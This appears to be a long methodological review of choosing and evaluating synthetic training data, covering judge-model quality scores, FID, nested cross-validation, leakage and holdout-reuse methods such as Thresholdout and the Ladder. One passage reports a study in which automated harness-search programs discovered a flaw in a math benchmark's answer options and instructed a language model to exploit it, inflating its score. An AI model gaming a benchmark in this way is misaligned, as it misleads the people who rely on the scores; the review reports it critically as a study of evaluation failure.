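For text, the quality score usually comes from another language model, which rates each synthetic example on whether its label is right and how well it is written. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, tested how well these ratings predict the usefulness of the examples in four African languages (Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba). They used two tasks, sorting news by topic and classifying sentiment, which gave eight combinations of task and language, or cells.

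Each cell had 64 real labelled examples and one pool of synthetic examples, all written by the same language model. Five filters each kept 64 of the synthetic examples. The simplest kept the first 64. Another kept those judged highest in quality, and a third combined quality with complexity and diversity. The last two, CoSDA-EQ and CoSDA-V2, rejected examples that looked too close to the test data, gave away their label through superficial features, or failed a check in which the language model rewrote the example to reverse its label. CoSDA-EQ then chose 64 of the remaining examples at random, and CoSDA-V2 ranked them. For each filter, Ha Xuan and colleagues trained a classifier on the real examples plus the 64 it had kept. They measured Macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each class and averages over the classes.

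| Filter | Labels judged correct | Judged quality | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 64 examples | 0.767 | 0.662 | 0.167 |
| Highest judged quality | 0.890 | 0.749 | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and diversity | 0.869 | 0.737 | 0.128 |
| CoSDA-EQ | 0.836 | 0.718 | 0.133 |
| CoSDA-V2 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.163 |

CoSDA-V2 had the most labels judged correct but did slightly worse than keeping the first 64 examples. Filtering by judged quality produced the best classifier. Ha Xuan and colleagues computed the rank correlation between label correctness and Macro-F1 over the five filters within each cell. The correlation averaged 0.04 across the eight cells. It was highest for Hausa sentiment (0.90) and negative in four cells.

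This comparison supports only tentative conclusions. The judge accepted 90.4% of the labels for one filter and 89.0% for the other, a difference of about one example in 64, so the two were nearly tied on correctness. Most of the quality filter's lead over CoSDA-V2 in Macro-F1 comes from a single cell, Amharic news. Without that cell, the lead shrinks from 0.039 to 0.011. When Ha Xuan and colleagues resampled the cells, the 95% interval for the improvement over keeping the first 64 examples ran from −0.020 to 0.093 for the quality filter and from −0.079 to 0.078 for CoSDA-V2.

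The classifiers were also very weak. With three equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a Macro-F1 of 0.167, and most of the averages in the table are at or below that. Without any synthetic data, the average was 0.116. In three cells, nearly all the classifiers had identical scores, so those cells couldn't show which filters were better. Ha Xuan and colleagues say the finding gets stronger when they leave these three out, because the quality filter's lead over CoSDA-V2 grows. But the correlation between average label correctness and average Macro-F1 also rises, from 0.10 to 0.50, which is evidence that the judge is more useful in the remaining cells. Both correlations are weak evidence, because they come from only five filters and one seed.

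The experiment also compares only filters that chose from the same pool, so the results can't show whether a judge could tell which language models generate good training data. That may be easier, since two generators can differ far more than two selections from the same output.

In the study, a large improvement in judged label correctness, from 77% to between 84% and 90%, didn't reliably lead to a better classifier. One possible reason is that the judge scores each example separately, while a classifier learns from the whole set and may benefit from some of the awkward examples that a strict filter removes. Ha Xuan and colleagues suggest this explanation for CoSDA-V2, which had its worst result in Amharic news, where two thirds of the examples in the pool failed the label-reversal check. They haven't tested it by adding CoSDA's rejection step to the quality filter.

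### Where quality scores do help

Quality scores are better at identifying helpful synthetic data when the generators differ a lot from one another. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, trained four kinds of generator on six image datasets, using only the classifier's training images, and averaged the results over three seeds. On five of the six datasets, generators whose images were easier to tell from real ones tended to help the classifier less.

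Their theory uses the total variation distance $d_{TV}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and the generated distribution give to the same event. If $R_P$ and $R_G$ are a classifier's error rates on real and generated images, then

$$|R_P - R_G| \le d_{TV}(P,G)$$

If a classifier gets 10% of real images wrong and 30% of generated ones, the distance between the real and generated data is at least 0.2. Kua and Song used their own classifiers to estimate a lower bound on this distance. Their theory also limits the gain from synthetic data to the classifier's room for improvement when trained on real data alone. In line with this, the most accurate type of classifier gained the least on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

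One of the four generators was much worse than the others, with an FID of 113.9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 11.0 or lower for the other three. Much of the pattern may come from the gap between that generator and the rest, which is easy to detect with FID. Kua and Song add that using the same number of images made by ordinary transformations of the real ones, without a generator, achieved most of the largest gains.

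Xing and colleagues had a similar result on microscope images of tissue, where FID ranked three generators in order of their effect on accuracy. The diffusion model had an FID of 62.6 and raised accuracy by 3.6 points, StyleGAN2 had an FID of 82.4 and barely changed accuracy, and VQ-VAE-2 had an FID of 201.9 and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Human judgement would have failed here, since two experts recognized only one in twelve of the StyleGAN2 images as fake. But ordinary flips, rotations and contrast changes raised accuracy by 4.1 points, although the resulting images had an FID of 185.9. A researcher who chose the option with the lowest FID would have rejected these transformations, which gave the largest gain.

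FID also had some value in the skin-lesion study. Kumarasinghe and colleagues generated 275,472 images at 16 settings and used each of 16 quality metrics to choose a training set from them. For one type of lesion, choosing by FID produced the best classifier. For another, it was no better than choosing at random. On the final test set, the method they built from these results beat random choice by about 0.03 and FID by about 0.015. The setting ranked best by FID also produced the images closest to the training photographs, which is a privacy risk when the photographs show patients.

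### Scoring by downstream performance

The alternative is to train a classifier with each candidate's data and score it on real validation images. Kumarasinghe and colleagues used such scores to weight each metric for each type of lesion, and also removed images too similar to a real one. With the network they had used for the scoring, their method beat FID on the test set by 0.0136 to 0.0164 in Macro-F2, which resembles Macro-F1 but penalizes missed cases more than false alarms. With a ResNet-50, it did not improve on FID.

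Scoring this way removes several faults of quality scores. Wrong labels lower the classifier's accuracy, exact copies fail to raise it, and features that matter only for photographs of cats and dogs don't affect the score. Faults that the validation images share, such as the letter R, remain. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) describe a more general version of this problem. People often turn to synthetic data because they have too few real examples from the place where they want to use a model, such as another hospital, and without those examples they can't check whether the synthetic data helped. The researchers consider the approach workable when there are enough real examples for validation but not for training, say hundreds instead of thousands.

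Scores from a few hundred examples are still noisy. At 80% accuracy, a score on 400 images has a standard error of two percentage points, which is larger than many of the gains in these studies. The problem is worse for rare classes. The rarest lesion in the skin study had 92 training images, so an 80/20 split leaves about 23 for validation, and one more correct answer raises the share of cases found by over four points. The best of 16 metrics for that class is bound to owe some of its lead to luck. FID may also have looked no better than random there only because 23 images are too few to show a difference.

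Another weakness of Simionescu and Costa's utility measure is that it divides one small difference by another. They don't calculate it when more real data raises the score by less than 0.001, and they repeat each evaluation on resampled data to measure how much the results vary. The choice of classifier still matters a great deal. In their artificial tests, half of the runs with a simple probabilistic classifier did not meet the minimum they had set for utility, while all of the runs with a nearest-neighbour classifier did.

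A noisy training run can still be a better guide than a quality score. In the model that treats scores as true performance plus noise, selecting by score captures a share of the available improvement equal to the correlation between the score and true performance. Selecting by a metric with a correlation of 0.47, about the best that Marian and colleagues found for potted plants, would capture 47% of it. One training run per generator does better unless the noise is more than 1.9 times as large as the true differences between generators. Their pretrained pedestrian runs had 0.85 points of noise, so the true differences would need a standard deviation of at least 0.45 points for a single run to match such a metric. If the generators are closer together than that, a single run is a worse guide, but a wrong choice also makes less difference to performance.

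## How should data be divided when augmentation is part of what is tuned?

A researcher who scores generators by training classifiers needs real data for training, validation and testing. With only a few hundred records, setting some aside for testing seriously reduces what is left for training and validation. Nested cross-validation uses every record for all three purposes in turn, but never tests a result on records used in any step that produced it.

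### Nested cross-validation with 600 records

Suppose a researcher has 600 real records and is comparing four generators. Each generator can add 0.5, 1 or 2 synthetic records per real training record, which makes 12 candidates. With five outer and five inner folds, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Divide the 600 records at random into five outer folds of 120. Set one aside as the test fold, which leaves 480.
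2. Divide the 480 into five inner folds of 96. Set one aside for validation, which leaves 384.
3. Fit all four generators on the 384 records, and produce 192, 384 and 768 synthetic records with each. Train 12 classifiers, each on the 384 real records plus one of the 12 synthetic sets, and score them on the 96 validation records.
4. Repeat step 3 with each of the other inner folds as the validation set. Average each candidate's five scores and pick the candidate with the highest average.
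5. Fit the winning generator again on all 480 records, produce the winning amount, train one classifier and score it on the 120 test records.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each of the other outer folds as the test fold, then compute one accuracy from all 600 predictions.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give a formula for the number of training runs. With $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $C$ candidates, it is

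$$K_o(K_iC+1) = 5 \times (5 \times 12 + 1) = 305$$

The generators need fitting too. One fit can supply all three amounts, so each of the 25 inner rounds needs four fits and each of the five outer rounds needs one, for a total of 105. If the generators are diffusion models, fitting them may take more compute than fitting the classifiers.

### What the final score measures

Suppose the accuracy from step 6 is 82%. This estimates how well the whole choosing procedure works when applied to 480 records of this kind. It isn't the accuracy of any one generator, because different outer folds may have had different winners. It also isn't quite the accuracy of the finished classifier, a drawback that Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*. To get that classifier, the researcher repeats the inner loop on all 600 records, which takes 60 runs to choose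 a candidate and one to train with it. The finished classifier will probably do slightly better than 82%, because it learns from 120 more real records than each of the five classifiers behind that estimate.

If the folds disagree about the winner, the researcher should keep the winner from the extra round on all 600 records and report the 82%. Taking the generator from the outer fold with the best test score would mean choosing by test scores, which are noisy. One score on 120 records has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the best of five equally good classifiers would score about four points too high. Baygin and colleagues also allow a rule based on the inner choices, such as taking the most frequent winner, if the researcher sets the rule in advance.

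Disagreement between folds usually means that the candidates are too close to tell apart with 480 records. A rule for near-ties, also set in advance, can favour the generator that needs less compute or the smaller amount of synthetic data. It also makes sense to include "no synthetic data" as a thirteenth candidate, because otherwise the procedure has to pick a generator even if all four do harm. This brings the total to 330 runs.

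### How augmentation leaks test data into training

Leakage occurs when information from the evaluation data affects how a model is trained or chosen. Augmentation can cause leakage that is easy to miss.

The simplest mistake is to augment first and split afterwards. Suppose the 600 records are photographs, and the researcher adds two rotated copies of each before dividing the resulting 1,800 images at random into five folds. About 96% of the images in a test fold then have another version of the same photograph in the training set. The classifier can get these images right by recognizing the photograph. The researcher should split the originals first and augment only the training part.

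Fitting a generator on all 600 records before the split causes the same problem, but it is harder to notice. The generator may reproduce some records almost exactly, and a few of those will belong to the test fold. Test data can also leak without copying, for example when SMOTE creates a synthetic record by interpolating between two neighbouring records and one of them is a test record. Generators that memorize more will tend to gain more from this leakage, so it can change which candidate wins as well as inflate its score.

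Baygin and colleagues set out which operations may use which part of the data. Applied to the study with 600 records, their rules come to this:

| Step | In each inner round | After choosing a winner | On the 120 test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, filling in missing values | Estimate from the 384 | Estimate again from the 480 | Apply unchanged |
| Fitting generators | Fit all four on the 384 | Fit the winner on the 480 | None |
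| Filtering synthetic records | Compare them with the 384 | Compare them with the 480 | None |
| Choosing generator and amount | Score on the 96 | Keep the choice | None |
| Deciding when to stop training | Watch the score on the 96 | Reuse the typical number of epochs | None |
| Measuring performance | Only to choose | None | Score once |

Fixed operations that don't have to be fitted to the data, such as converting inches to centimetres, can come before the split. Rotation by up to 30 degrees doesn't have to be fitted either, but the rotated copies still have to go in the same part of the split as their originals.

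The 96 validation records and the 120 test records stay real throughout. Adding synthetic records would make these small sets larger but could inflate the scores, because a classifier trained on one generator's output tends to do well on more of that output, whether or not it resembles real data. Goldfeder and colleagues' search, which used altered copies of single photographs as validation data, is a warning because it gave a worse result on pet breeds than not searching. The evaluation records should also keep their natural mix of classes. If 5% of real patients have a disease, a test fold balanced with synthetic patients no longer measures how well the classifier works at that rate.

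### The PaMIR protocol

Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) built many of these rules into *PaMIR*, a benchmark of 19 public datasets on loan defaults and bankruptcies. One part of its software tests whether synthetic training records improve predictions on real ones. It splits the data into five folds before fitting any generator, and it never augments the held-out records. It also uses a fresh copy of each generator in every fold, because the records held out in one fold are training records in the other four, and a generator kept from an earlier fold would already have been fitted to them.

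People often generate a large pool of synthetic records once and reuse it in every experiment. PaMIR's software rejects such a pool unless the researcher registers a separate one for each fold or explicitly states that sharing it is safe. After each fold, it also counts the synthetic records that exactly match a held-out record but no training record. It first converts all records to the same format so that it doesn't miss a copy that stores 3 as 3.0. The check doesn't catch near-copies, such as a borrower's record with the income changed by one euro.

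The protocol trains every classifier twice on the same folds, with and without the synthetic records, and reports the difference. Liashkov and colleagues tried this on 1,000 German loan records with two deliberately faulty generators. One added random noise to copies of training records, and the other drew every column independently, which destroyed the relationships between columns. Each fold had 800 real training records and 1,867 synthetic ones. Adding the synthetic records lowered ROC AUC from 0.767 to 0.744. But the change had a standard deviation of 0.062 across folds, and two of the five folds showed an improvement, so a researcher who had used only one of those two splits would have reported that the faulty generators helped.

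PaMIR's single loop is enough to measure the benefit of one generator and one amount, both fixed in advance. If the researcher runs it for all 12 candidates and reports the largest improvement, that figure overestimates the benefit even though no record has leaked. Choosing among the candidates therefore requires the second loop or a separate test set.

### A test set opened once

With more data, the researcher can replace the outer loop with a single test set. If they set aside 120 of the 600 records at the start, choosing among 12 candidates on the other 480 takes 61 training runs instead of 305. However, the final score is then measured on 120 records instead of 600.

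This works only if the researcher opens the test set once. Suppose someone compares 50 models on the same 200 test cases, and every model has a true accuracy of 86%. Baygin and colleagues calculate that the highest score averages 91.2% if the scores are independent. The normal model used earlier gives 91.5%.

If the models share half of the noise variance because they are tested on the same cases, the best score averages about 90%, which is still four points too high.

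Baygin and colleagues also give a worked example, with invented counts, in which the winner scores 92.0% on the reused test set and 86.0% on 200 fresh cases. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the first score runs from 88.0% to 95.5%. It misses the true value because it accounts for the sampling of cases but not for the selection of the winner from 50 models. The single-use test set removes this upward bias, but with 200 cases the interval for the second score is still wide, from 81.0% to 90.5%. Narrowing it to two points either way would take almost 1,200 cases.

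Once a researcher changes anything in response to a test result, the test set has become a validation set, and an unbiased final score requires new data.

### Choices made after a look at the results

Many tuning choices never appear in the list of candidates. For example, a researcher might see a disappointing score, remove the synthetic images that look blurry, and keep that filter because the next score is better. Sauer and colleagues argue that trying out ways of preparing data is a form of tuning that often goes unreported because people don't recognize it as tuning. Their example, a study of palliative care costs in Germany, had five such decisions with two or four reasonable options each, including how to treat outliers and how to group ages. That gives at least 64 combinations before anyone adjusts the learning algorithm.

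The wording of a language model's prompt is an obvious example of an augmentation choice that can enlarge the search. Suppose the researcher with 600 records tries five prompts with each of the 12 candidates. The search then has 60 candidates, though a paper might mention only 12. Each candidate's average inner score rests on 480 records, with a standard error of about 1.8 points at 80% accuracy. If all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be too high by an average of 3.0 points with 12 candidates and 4.2 points with 60. The actual errors would be smaller because the candidates share validation records.

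Nested cross-validation can account for this if the five prompts become part of the candidate list, and the procedure then takes 1,505 training runs. It can't account for a prompt that the researcher rewrote after seeing the outer scores, because the test folds have influenced the choice. It also can't easily repeat decisions made by hand. Sauer and colleagues note that a researcher may not even remember everything they tried, let alone be able to repeat it the same way for each fold. The practical solution is to make such decisions freely on one part of the data and keep another part untouched until the decisions are final.

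Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) set aside half of their data in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, where they predict outcomes for American families by the time a child is 15. They used nested cross-validation on 2,121 of the 4,242 families and repeatedly adjusted how they prepared that half and which settings they searched. They plan to run the finished procedure once on the other half after hearing from reviewers and editors.

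### When choosing does harm

Nested cross-validation measures how well the choosing procedure performs, but the procedure may still be a bad one. Huang (2026) gives an example in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, which is about comparing networks rather than augmentation. Huang trained three kinds of image network on three datasets, with 50 runs per combination. Accuracy varied between runs because of the seeds. Huang asked whether statistics logged early in training, such as the validation loss, could explain some of this variation, so that subtracting the explained part would make comparisons more precise.

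The logs contained between 672 and 1,719 statistics for each combination. Huang sorted them into five families, which made 45 cases, and looked for the most useful statistic in each. When Huang chose the statistic using all 50 runs, adjusting for it reduced the variation in 44 of the 45 cases. When Huang chose it using only the roughly 40 runs in each training fold, adjusting for it increased the variation among the held-out runs in 39 of the 45.

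The first result looks better partly because the runs used to evaluate the adjustment had also been used to help choose it. Even if 200 statistics were unrelated to accuracy and to each other, the best of them would typically appear to explain about 20% of the variation across 40 runs by chance. The logged statistics are strongly correlated with each other, so the real effect of chance is smaller, but it was enough to hide the useful ones. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, one early validation statistic explained 23% of the variation. Letting each fold pick its own statistic from the whole pool increased the variation by 38%. Using the validation loss a third of the way through training, which Huang had chosen in advance, reduced it by 14%.

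Choosing inside the folds sometimes worked. With ConvNeXt, another of the three networks, picking from the whole pool reduced the variation on all three datasets, by up to 34%. Across the nine combinations, the statistic fixed in advance helped in five and picking from the pool helped in three. Comparing 12 generators is a much smaller search than this one, but searching through hundreds of augmentation policies with a few hundred validation images resembles it.

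The families study shows the same weakness with ordinary prediction models. Cantrell and colleagues used the inner folds to choose among up to 340 combinations of data scaling, variable selection and model type for each of 484 outcomes. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen combination did worse on the outer folds than a regression with a single variable, although that regression was one of the candidates. They attribute this to chance differences between the inner and outer folds. Most of these losses were probably small, since hardly anything about the families was predictable and the chosen combination was typically barely better than the simple regression. But a researcher who looked only at the inner scores could not have known that the search had gained so little.

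### Cost and small folds

If one training run takes two hours, 305 runs take 25 days on one GPU, and repeating each run with three seeds takes 76 days. Using three inner folds instead of five reduces the count to 185 runs, and a single inner split reduces it to 65. Sauer and colleagues consider a single inner split acceptable because the inner scores only have to identify a good candidate, not measure its accuracy precisely. A single split makes the choice noisier, though, and the tabular searches described earlier suggest that repeated cross-validation is better for models that train quickly. For networks that train slowly, Baygin and colleagues accept one split into training, validation and test sets, with a few seeds. They see little need for nesting if the researcher fixed every choice before looking at the data.

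Small outer folds are a problem for rare classes. If 5% of the 600 records are positive, each test fold contains about six positive cases, and detecting one more raises recall by 17 percentage points. Pooling the predictions from all five folds helps, but there are still only 30 positive cases.

The differences between the five outer scores are also a poor guide to the uncertainty of the result. Any two outer training sets have 360 of their 480 records in common, so the scores aren't independent and the usual standard error formula doesn't apply.

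### Grouped and time-ordered records

The procedure above assumes that the 600 records are independent. Suppose instead that they are brain recordings from 30 people, with 20 from each. Baygin and colleagues use an approximation for how much independent information such data contain:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{600}{1+19 \times 0.6} \approx 48$$

Here $N$ is the number of records, $m$ is the number per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between records from the same person, which they set at 0.6. In an invented example with this structure, accuracy is 97% when the split ignores whose records are whose and 71% when all of a person's records go into either the training set or the test fold. The lower figure is the relevant one for a classifier that will be used on new people.

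Augmentation makes it more important to group data by person. A synthetic recording based on one person's data has to stay on the same side of the split as the rest of that person's data. The inner folds need the same separation as the outer ones. If they split people's records at random, a generator that imitates individuals in the training set can get the best score in the inner comparison, and the outer test will show only that the choice was poor.

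Records with a time order need to be split by date, but even then the split may leak. A bank that trains on loans issued before 2016 and tests on loans from 2016 is using outcomes that nobody knew at the start of 2016, because a loan issued in December 2015 takes months or years to be repaid or go bad. Liashkov and colleagues point out that two credit tasks in a large benchmark for tabular data have no gap between the training and test periods. To match real use, the gap must be as long as it takes for outcomes to become known, and the generator must not learn from outcomes in the gap either.

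### Flaws that every split shares

Splitting at random gives every part of the data the same faults, such as the letter R in the chest X-rays. Mintun and colleagues proposed holding out whole kinds of corruption for this reason. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a particularly clear case. It studies programs that automatically rewrite the prompts, tools and code around a language model to raise its benchmark score, so this is again evidence about search and not about augmentation.

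One of their benchmarks, LiveMath, contains multiple-choice questions about research mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. The option stating this was the right answer all 21 times. All three search programs found this pattern and in some way instructed the language model to pick that option. The validation and test questions had the same flaw. After one search, a small language model correctly answered all 53 test questions that had such an option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't. Its overall test accuracy of 60% is therefore a poor measure of its mathematical ability, even though the search never used the test questions.

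Ding and colleagues also tested whether choosing by a separate validation set would help. Across 16 combinations of language model and benchmark, it raised the test score in 10 and lowered it in 6. The average improvement was 8.0 and 8.5 points on two of the benchmarks but only 0.8 on LiveMath, where the same trick also worked on the validation questions. A language model that writes extra training questions in the style of LiveMath would probably reproduce the trick, and no division of the data would reveal it. A researcher could find it by reading what the winning generator produces, then separately scoring the questions that contain the suspicious option and those that don't.

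A generator pretrained on web data may already have learned a public test set, even if the researcher splits the 600 records perfectly. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a simulated home, Ding and colleagues kept several types of task out of the search, yet the resulting programs still solved nearly all the test tasks. They suspect that the language model writing the programs had already learned the benchmark in its own training. Test records collected after the generator's training data ended would rule out such prior exposure.

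## How can a study limit and report the effect of its own selection?

Dividing the data properly gives an unbiased estimate of how well a search works, but the search may still pick a poor augmentation. To improve the choice, a researcher can allocate the training budget differently, put the same effort into simple alternatives, and keep a simple policy when a complicated one scores only slightly higher.

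### Fewer candidates and more runs

Under the model of true performance plus noise, extra candidates of the same kind do no harm by themselves. But each run used on a new candidate leaves one fewer for measuring the others. Suppose a researcher is limited to 60 training runs. The candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the seed adds noise of 1 point to each run, and the validation set is so large that its own noise doesn't matter. The table gives expected values in points.

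| How the researcher spends 60 runs | Winner's true advantage over the average candidate | Optimism of its score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 candidates, 1 run each | 0.52 | 2.07 |
| 20 candidates, 3 runs each | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 12 candidates, 5 runs each | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 6 candidates, 10 runs each | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| 40 candidates once, then 4 new runs for each of the best 5 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

The short list in the last row gives the best choice because the researcher picks among the five candidates using only the new runs, discarding the lucky scores that helped some of them onto the list. The winner's new score is still about 0.4 points too high, since it is the best of five. A few more runs of the winner alone would remove that excess. Removing luck with the validation images requires new images, not just new seeds.

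Some recent studies rerun what they selected. *Mars-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image tasks about Mars, tunes each model, then retrains it with the chosen settings on seven seeds. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reviews 19 evaluations of programs that help a language model propose research hypotheses. One program scored 1.98 higher than the plain language model over eight runs and 1.77 higher over 24 fresh runs, so most of its lead was real. The small gains that Marian and colleagues found with pretrained detectors vanished when they tried new seeds, and no one could have distinguished the two cases using only the original scores.

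### The same effort for the baseline

Researchers usually compare a policy found by search with a default such as TrivialAugment. If the search scored 50 policies once each and the researcher ran the default once, the winning policy would appear 1.35 points better on average, even if all 51 were equally good and the seed added only 0.6 points of noise. The winner therefore needs new runs before the comparison, and the default needs as many.

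TrivialAugment has almost no settings of its own to tune, but the learning rate, weight decay and length of training affect results under every policy. If the researcher tunes these for the searched policy, TrivialAugment should get the same number of trials. Random policies from the same search space are a second useful baseline. Their average score shows how well policies in the space perform without search. Comparing the searched policy with the best of as many random policies as the search evaluated shows whether the search algorithm beats random sampling.

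*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the same advice about tuning baselines. The evidence for it is mostly indirect. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one network design on the test set and its seven rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 designs across five benchmarks overtook at least one rival. When they tuned every design on the test set, only two did. The favoured design's advantage was access to the test set rather than more trials, but either one inflates a single side's score. They also cite a 2021 comparison by Brigato and colleagues, in which a baseline with a tuned learning rate, weight decay and batch size beat several specialised methods.

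### The one-standard-error rule

A researcher can find the candidate with the best cross-validation score, calculate the standard error of that score, and keep the simplest candidate whose score is within one standard error of the best. The researcher has to rank the candidates by simplicity before anyone sees the scores. Breiman and colleagues used this rule in 1984 to choose among decision trees of different sizes, according to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022).

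Suppose a researcher has 1,000 photographs split into five folds of 200 and compares three augmentation policies, listed from simplest to most complicated. The accuracies are invented.

| Policy | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 88.5 | 91.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 89.4 |
| One random transformation | 88.5 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
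| Searched policy | 88.5 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 91.5 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

The searched policy's five scores have a standard deviation of 1.66 points, so the standard error of its mean is $1.66/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.74. Any policy that scores above 89.26%, which is one standard error below that mean, is close enough, and the rule keeps flips and crops.

That calculation is probably too simple, because most of the variation comes from some folds being harder than others, which affects all three policies alike. *Identifying and Fitting Eclipse Maps of Exoplanets with Cross-Validation* (2024) describes a better one, which takes the difference between two candidates in each fold and uses the standard error of those differences. The searched policy beats flips and crops by 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.24, a fairly clear lead. It beats the single random transformation by only 0.2 points, less than the standard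 error of 0.25. The researcher should therefore keep the single random transformation and accept an estimated loss of 0.2 points.

*Resonance Statistics -Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026), a study of nuclear data, reports that the original rule led to models with far too few resonances (peaks in how strongly a nucleus reacts), while a corrected version that allows for shared data came close to the right number.

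*Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) points out that the choice of one standard error is a convention with no deeper justification. The standard error is also only approximate, because no unbiased estimate of it exists from a single round of cross-validation (*Cross-validation*, 2021). A more serious problem for augmentation searches is that the rule ignores the number of candidates. If 50 policies are equally good and their errors are independent, a default among them has only about a one in eight chance of scoring within one standard error of the best.

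The rule also needs a sensible order of simplicity. The order can be based on the number of operations or the amount of computation. It shouldn't be based on the strength of distortion, because weak distortion isn't simpler than strong distortion and small trials already favour settings that are too weak. For unrelated generators, *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) offers a variant that needs no order of simplicity. Applied to accuracy, it subtracts one standard error from every score and picks the highest result. A generator at 91% with a standard error of 2 points would rank below one at 90% with a standard error of 0.5 points.

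### The reusable holdout

A researcher who adjusts each new augmentation in response to the last score gradually fits the choice to the particular held-out images. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that reveals less about those images. The researcher can't see the holdout scores directly and has to go through a program:

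1. The researcher submits a trained model and an estimate of its accuracy, normally its accuracy on the training data.
2. The program measures the model's accuracy on the holdout set and compares it with the estimate.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which the program blurs with random noise, it returns the estimate unchanged.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
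5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any one record. No single image has much influence on the answers, so the researcher can't learn enough from them to fit the holdout set. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the estimates are badly wrong only a limited number of times.

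A test of Thresholdout used 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples with 10,000 random features and random labels, so no classifier could truly be more than 50% accurate. When an analyst used an ordinary holdout set both to pick features and to test the classifier, the reported accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, it stayed close to 50%. In a second test, where 20 features were weakly informative, an analyst using Thresholdout could still find a good classifier.

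The proof needs far more data than this. For 100 questions, a budget of 10 and a 95% chance that every answer is within five points, the theorem requires about 55 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues found in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) that such worst-case guarantees often do no better than splitting the data and using each part once. Their own method calculates a confidence interval for each answer from what actually happened in the analysis, which can give much tighter guarantees.

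Augmentation creates a further difficulty because a deep network may get nearly all its training images right but only 90% of new ones, so almost every question would exceed the threshold and use up the budget. But the theorem allows the estimate to come from elsewhere. A researcher could choose policies on an ordinary validation set, submit the validation score as the estimate, and use the program only to check for serious overfitting. With the experiment's threshold of four points, the program couldn't rank two policies that differ by half a point.

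### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler mechanism for contest leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if the score clearly beats the entrant's previous best. If $S_t$ is the accuracy of submission $t$ on the held-out data and $R_{t-1}$ is the score on display, then

$$R_t = \begin{cases} S_t & \text{if } S_t > R_{t-1} + \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

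where $\eta$ is a fixed step, and the program rounds each published score to a multiple of it. Someone who submits a slightly worse model and someone who submits a terrible one both see the old score again, so small fluctuations reveal almost nothing.

A second version calculates the step from the difference between the new model's and the leader's scores on each image. The step is the standard error of the average difference. If exactly one of the two models is right on 4% of 1,000 images, the new model has to beat the leader by more than 0.63 percentage points.

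For $k$ submissions and $n$ images, the error of the displayed score is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ with a suitable fixed step. Under the voting attack that combines random answers, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is much worse when there are many submissions. The guarantee is still loose. For 100 submissions on 10,000 images, it only places the displayed score within about 15 points of the truth, with 95% probability. A standard bound would give two points if all 100 models had been fixed in advance.

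The self-adjusting version of the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, its error stayed within what chance alone would produce, while the score on a Kaggle-style leaderboard became badly inflated. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. Because that contest had little overfitting, the replay shows that the Ladder does no harm to a leaderboard, but it can't show that the Ladder would have corrected an overfitted one.

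The Ladder suits a person who wants to know whether the latest idea beats the previous best, but not a search like AutoAugment's, which needs a score for every policy, including the bad ones. It also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five colleagues who test on the same images and share their results are in the same position as one person with five accounts.

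### Correcting the winner's score

After a search, a researcher can estimate how much the selection inflated the winning score. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, do this without training any more models. In the study with 600 records and 12 candidates, ordinary five-fold cross-validation leaves a table of 600 rows and 12 columns, with one held-out prediction per record and candidate. The correction then works as follows:

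1. Draw 600 rows at random with replacement. About 380 different records appear, some of them several times.
2. Find the candidate with the highest accuracy on the drawn rows.
3. Measure that candidate's accuracy on the roughly 220 records that weren't drawn.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and average the results.

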